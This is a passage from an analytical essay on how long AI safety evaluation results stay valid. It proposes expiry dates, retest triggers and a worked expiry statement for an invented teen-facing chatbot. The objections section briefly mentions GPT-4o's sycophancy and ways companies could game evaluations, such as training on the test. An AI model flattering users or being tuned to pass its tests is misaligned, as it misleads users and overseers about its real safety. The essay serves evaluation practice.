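
1 − e^(−0.1 × 6) = 45%

That would be unacceptable for most decisions about a product for teenagers. *The AI Evaluability Gap* similarly concludes that how often to re-certify should depend on how fast the evidence decays. If harmful changes are very rare or do little damage, the expiry date can be far off.

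The fifth premise has the least support. Only three of the 40 studies that Iacono examined had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Researchers have less reason to retest than a company with a product on sale, so companies may retest more often. An expiry date has little benefit for a company that already reviews its results regularly, though it also adds little work.

### One test, several claims

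A single test can support claims that expire at different times. EuroSCORE still ranked heart patients by risk well after a decade, but its predicted death rates had become badly wrong. With a single expiry date, either the ranking would have been retired too early or the death rates would have stayed in use too long.

Iacono therefore recommends updating individual claims rather than whole papers. Rankings and statements about what AI can or can't do may need review after every major release. Findings about how much people trust AI, or how it changes their work, often stay valid longer. The chatbot company's launch test could support a claim about the general public for some months, but a claim to be safer than a rival would need review as soon as either company released a new version.

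### Naming the triggers in advance

A company can't tell which changes matter unless it has recorded what the claim depends on. Srivastava proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the components it depends on and how important each one is. The response to a change then depends on that importance and on the size of the change:

| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
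|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Srivastava describes these responses as illustrative defaults. If an entry in the register lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so a company can't avoid testing by leaving the list blank. The components Srivastava names are parts of the system, its data and its controls. A company should add its users and its behavioural standard, so that a rise in teenage use or a new rule on self-harm also counts as a change.

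The company should write the triggers before it needs them, for the same reason that Gekker and colleagues want danger thresholds set before the scores are known. Once a product is selling well, its managers have a strong reason to call any change minor. Reynolds also wants evaluators to state beforehand what would count as an inconclusive result. Otherwise a company might run a small retest, find no significant increase in failures and wrongly conclude that failures had not increased.

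### Why triggers need a maximum age

A trigger for retesting works only if somebody notices the change. Stelling and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind's commitment to reassess a model if it has "meaningful new capabilities" for this reason. They argue that by the time anyone notices a jump in ability, it may be too large for the existing safeguards. Testing at regular intervals avoids relying on someone to notice.

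Relying on dates alone, however, requires more frequent testing. Suppose that harmful changes occur at a total rate of 0.1 a month, and that triggers catch four in five of them, which the company deals with promptly. Only 0.02 a month then go unnoticed, and the chance of at least one unnoticed change in six months falls from 45% to 11%. Without triggers, the company would have to test about every five weeks to keep the risk that low.

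### What to do when a result expires

The remedy depends on what has changed. Evaluators can reweight existing results when the mix of user groups already tested changes, and regrade stored replies, where those replies allow it, when the rules or the grader change. A new system needs a rerun, and a worn-out test or an untested group of users needs new cases. The wrong remedy can be worse than doing nothing because it may give false reassurance.

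Until the new evidence arrives, the company doesn't know whether its claim is true. In Srivastava's scheme, a claim that loses its evidence becomes "unresolved", neither safe nor refuted. Treating every expired result as a failure would force companies to withdraw products that may be sound, and would give them a reason to set distant expiry dates and weak triggers. But if a company could keep relying on an expired result, the expiry would have no effect.

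Under Srivastava's rules, a company waiting for a retest can rely on the old evidence to continue the existing use until a stated deadline, but not to expand it. If an unresolved claim concerns a serious harm, the company must also have a tested control, outside the model, that stops that kind of harm from reaching people. Offering the product to fewer people isn't enough, because those who still use it face the same danger.

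### An expiry statement for the chatbot

Suppose the invented company tested its chatbot on 1 December 2026 and graded 400 extra teenage conversations, with the same 6% failure rate. Its expiry statement might begin like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot mishandles fewer than 2% of sensitive conversations with the general public |
| Not covered | Use in schools, languages other than English, and how much harm a mishandled conversation does |
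| Result | 1.25%, with a plausible range of about 0.9% to 1.8% |
| Test cases | 1,900 adult and 500 teenage conversations, weighted to match the users |
| Configuration | Dated model version, system prompt 14, safety filter 3, no web search, no memory |
| Users | 95% adults and 5% teenagers, by declared age |
| Standard | The company's rules of 1 October 2026, applied by trained staff |
| Maximum age | Three months, to 1 March 2027 |
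| Person responsible | The head of evaluation, who does not report to the product's manager |

The second part lists the triggers and the first response to each:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Teenagers reach 15% of sensitive conversations over four weeks | Reweight at once, then grade 500 new teenage conversations |
| A group missing from the test reaches 5% of sensitive conversations | Build and run cases for that group |
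| The company plans to sell to schools or another new kind of customer | Test with suitable cases before the sale |
| The model, system prompt, tools, memory or filters change | Rerun the test, before release if possible |
| The company changes its rules or its graders | Regrade the stored replies, adding new cases if the old ones can't show a breach |
| Monitoring finds 29 or more failures among 1,400 conversations in a week | Find the cause, then choose a remedy |
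| Someone publishes a new way around the safeguards | Have specialists try it on the chatbot |

The statement must also specify what happens to the product during a new test. After a trigger, the company may keep serving existing users for up to 14 days, but it may not add customers or features, or advertise the 1.25%. If the trigger concerns teenagers, the company answers their sensitive messages with a text that its staff wrote in advance. The text gives a helpline number and encourages them to talk to someone they trust. If the chatbot hasn't passed after 14 days, everyone who sends a sensitive message gets this text. The chatbot stays on because switching it off, though simpler, could leave a person in distress with no reply. The company gets no 14-day allowance after 1 March, because it has known that date from the start and can finish the new test before then.

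The 15% trigger gives the company time to act before teenagers reach 20% of conversations, the point at which the estimated failure rate reaches the limit. At 15%, the estimate is

0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 6% = 1.75%

If the teenage share rises by 25 points in a year, as in the earlier example, the company has about ten weeks between the two points. Even with the extra 400 conversations, the true teenage failure rate could be 8%, which would make the overall failure rate 2.05% when the trigger fired. A more cautious company would therefore set the trigger at 12%.

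The other numbers are also judgements. A missing group that makes up 5% of conversations would have to fail more than 16% of the time to push the overall failure rate over the limit. The interval formula gave 3.7 months for a product with a dated model version, but the rates behind that figure were guesses, so the maximum is three months.

Some triggers depend on information that the company doesn't have. Reynolds points out that a company using somebody else's model needs to hear about changes to the model, its safety layer and its interface. The chatbot company should therefore have a contract that requires its supplier to give notice of these changes, and run a small daily check in case the supplier forgets.

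### Objections

A company that sets no expiry date has in effect chosen an unlimited period, which is much harder to defend than three months, even though any exact date is arbitrary. There is no scientific reason to choose 1 March over 1 April, and Iacono, who uses "half-lives" as a metaphor, estimates no general rate of decay. The company can't show at the start that its first date is right, but it can revise the date as it learns, as laboratories do when they recalibrate their instruments.

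Cost is a more practical worry, and frequent testing can also make a test less useful. But replacing an expired result doesn't always require a full test. Iacono suggests choosing in advance a small "sentinel" set of the cases most likely to change the conclusion. Suppose the company keeps 200 difficult conversations, of which the launch version failed 20. If the overall failure rate rises from 1.25% to 2%, and failures on the difficult conversations rise in proportion, there should now be 32. This increase is nearly as easy to distinguish from chance as a rise from 25 to 40 failures in 2,000 ordinary conversations, and the check uses a tenth as many conversations.

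The weak point is the assumption that failures rise in proportion. Iacono leaves open for future research whether small sets can predict the results of full reruns. A set built from known weaknesses may also miss a new one, so the company still needs occasional full tests with fresh cases. Some results have no easy check. For example, METR couldn't simply repeat its trial with programmers once many of them refused to work without AI. In such cases the claim should lapse, and people should cite the result only as a dated observation.

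A company could also avoid a retest by splitting one large update into ten that are each too small to trigger it. Srivastava acknowledges that the proposed register doesn't model this and recommends a limit on accumulated changes. The chatbot's statement avoids the problem by requiring a rerun after any change, but a full rerun for every reworded sentence in the system prompt would be excessive. The company could rerun the 200 difficult conversations after each small edit and the full test after every fifth small edit.

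A maximum age for results limits the damage when people miss or weaken the triggers for retesting, provided the new test is done honestly. It doesn't help if the company falsifies the share of its users who are teenagers or trains its chatbot on the test. Putting the burden of proof on the company, as DO-330 does, gives it less to gain from staying silent, but only outsiders with access to the system and its records could detect deliberate deception.

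The most troubling objection is that an unexpired date may falsely reassure readers. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of a good evaluation, although it shows only that they filled in the form. Expiry statements carry the same risk: OpenAI could have written a flawless one for GPT-4o in April 2025 and still missed the model's sycophancy. Listing what the claim doesn't cover may help, and so may writing "expires no later than" instead of "valid until". But nobody has tested how readers respond to such wording, and some may check less carefully when they see a date. If many did, companies would have a reason to use the dates only internally.

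No list of triggers can include a change that nobody has thought of, and a maximum age only limits how long such a change goes unnoticed. There is no direct evidence that expiry statements lead to better decisions, and Srivastava and Iacono both say that their schemes are untested. A company could collect such evidence by recording, each time a result expires, whether the new check changed what the company did. If 30 checks in a row changed nothing, the true share of checks that would change something is probably below about 10%, and the company could consider checking less often unless the harm at stake is severe.
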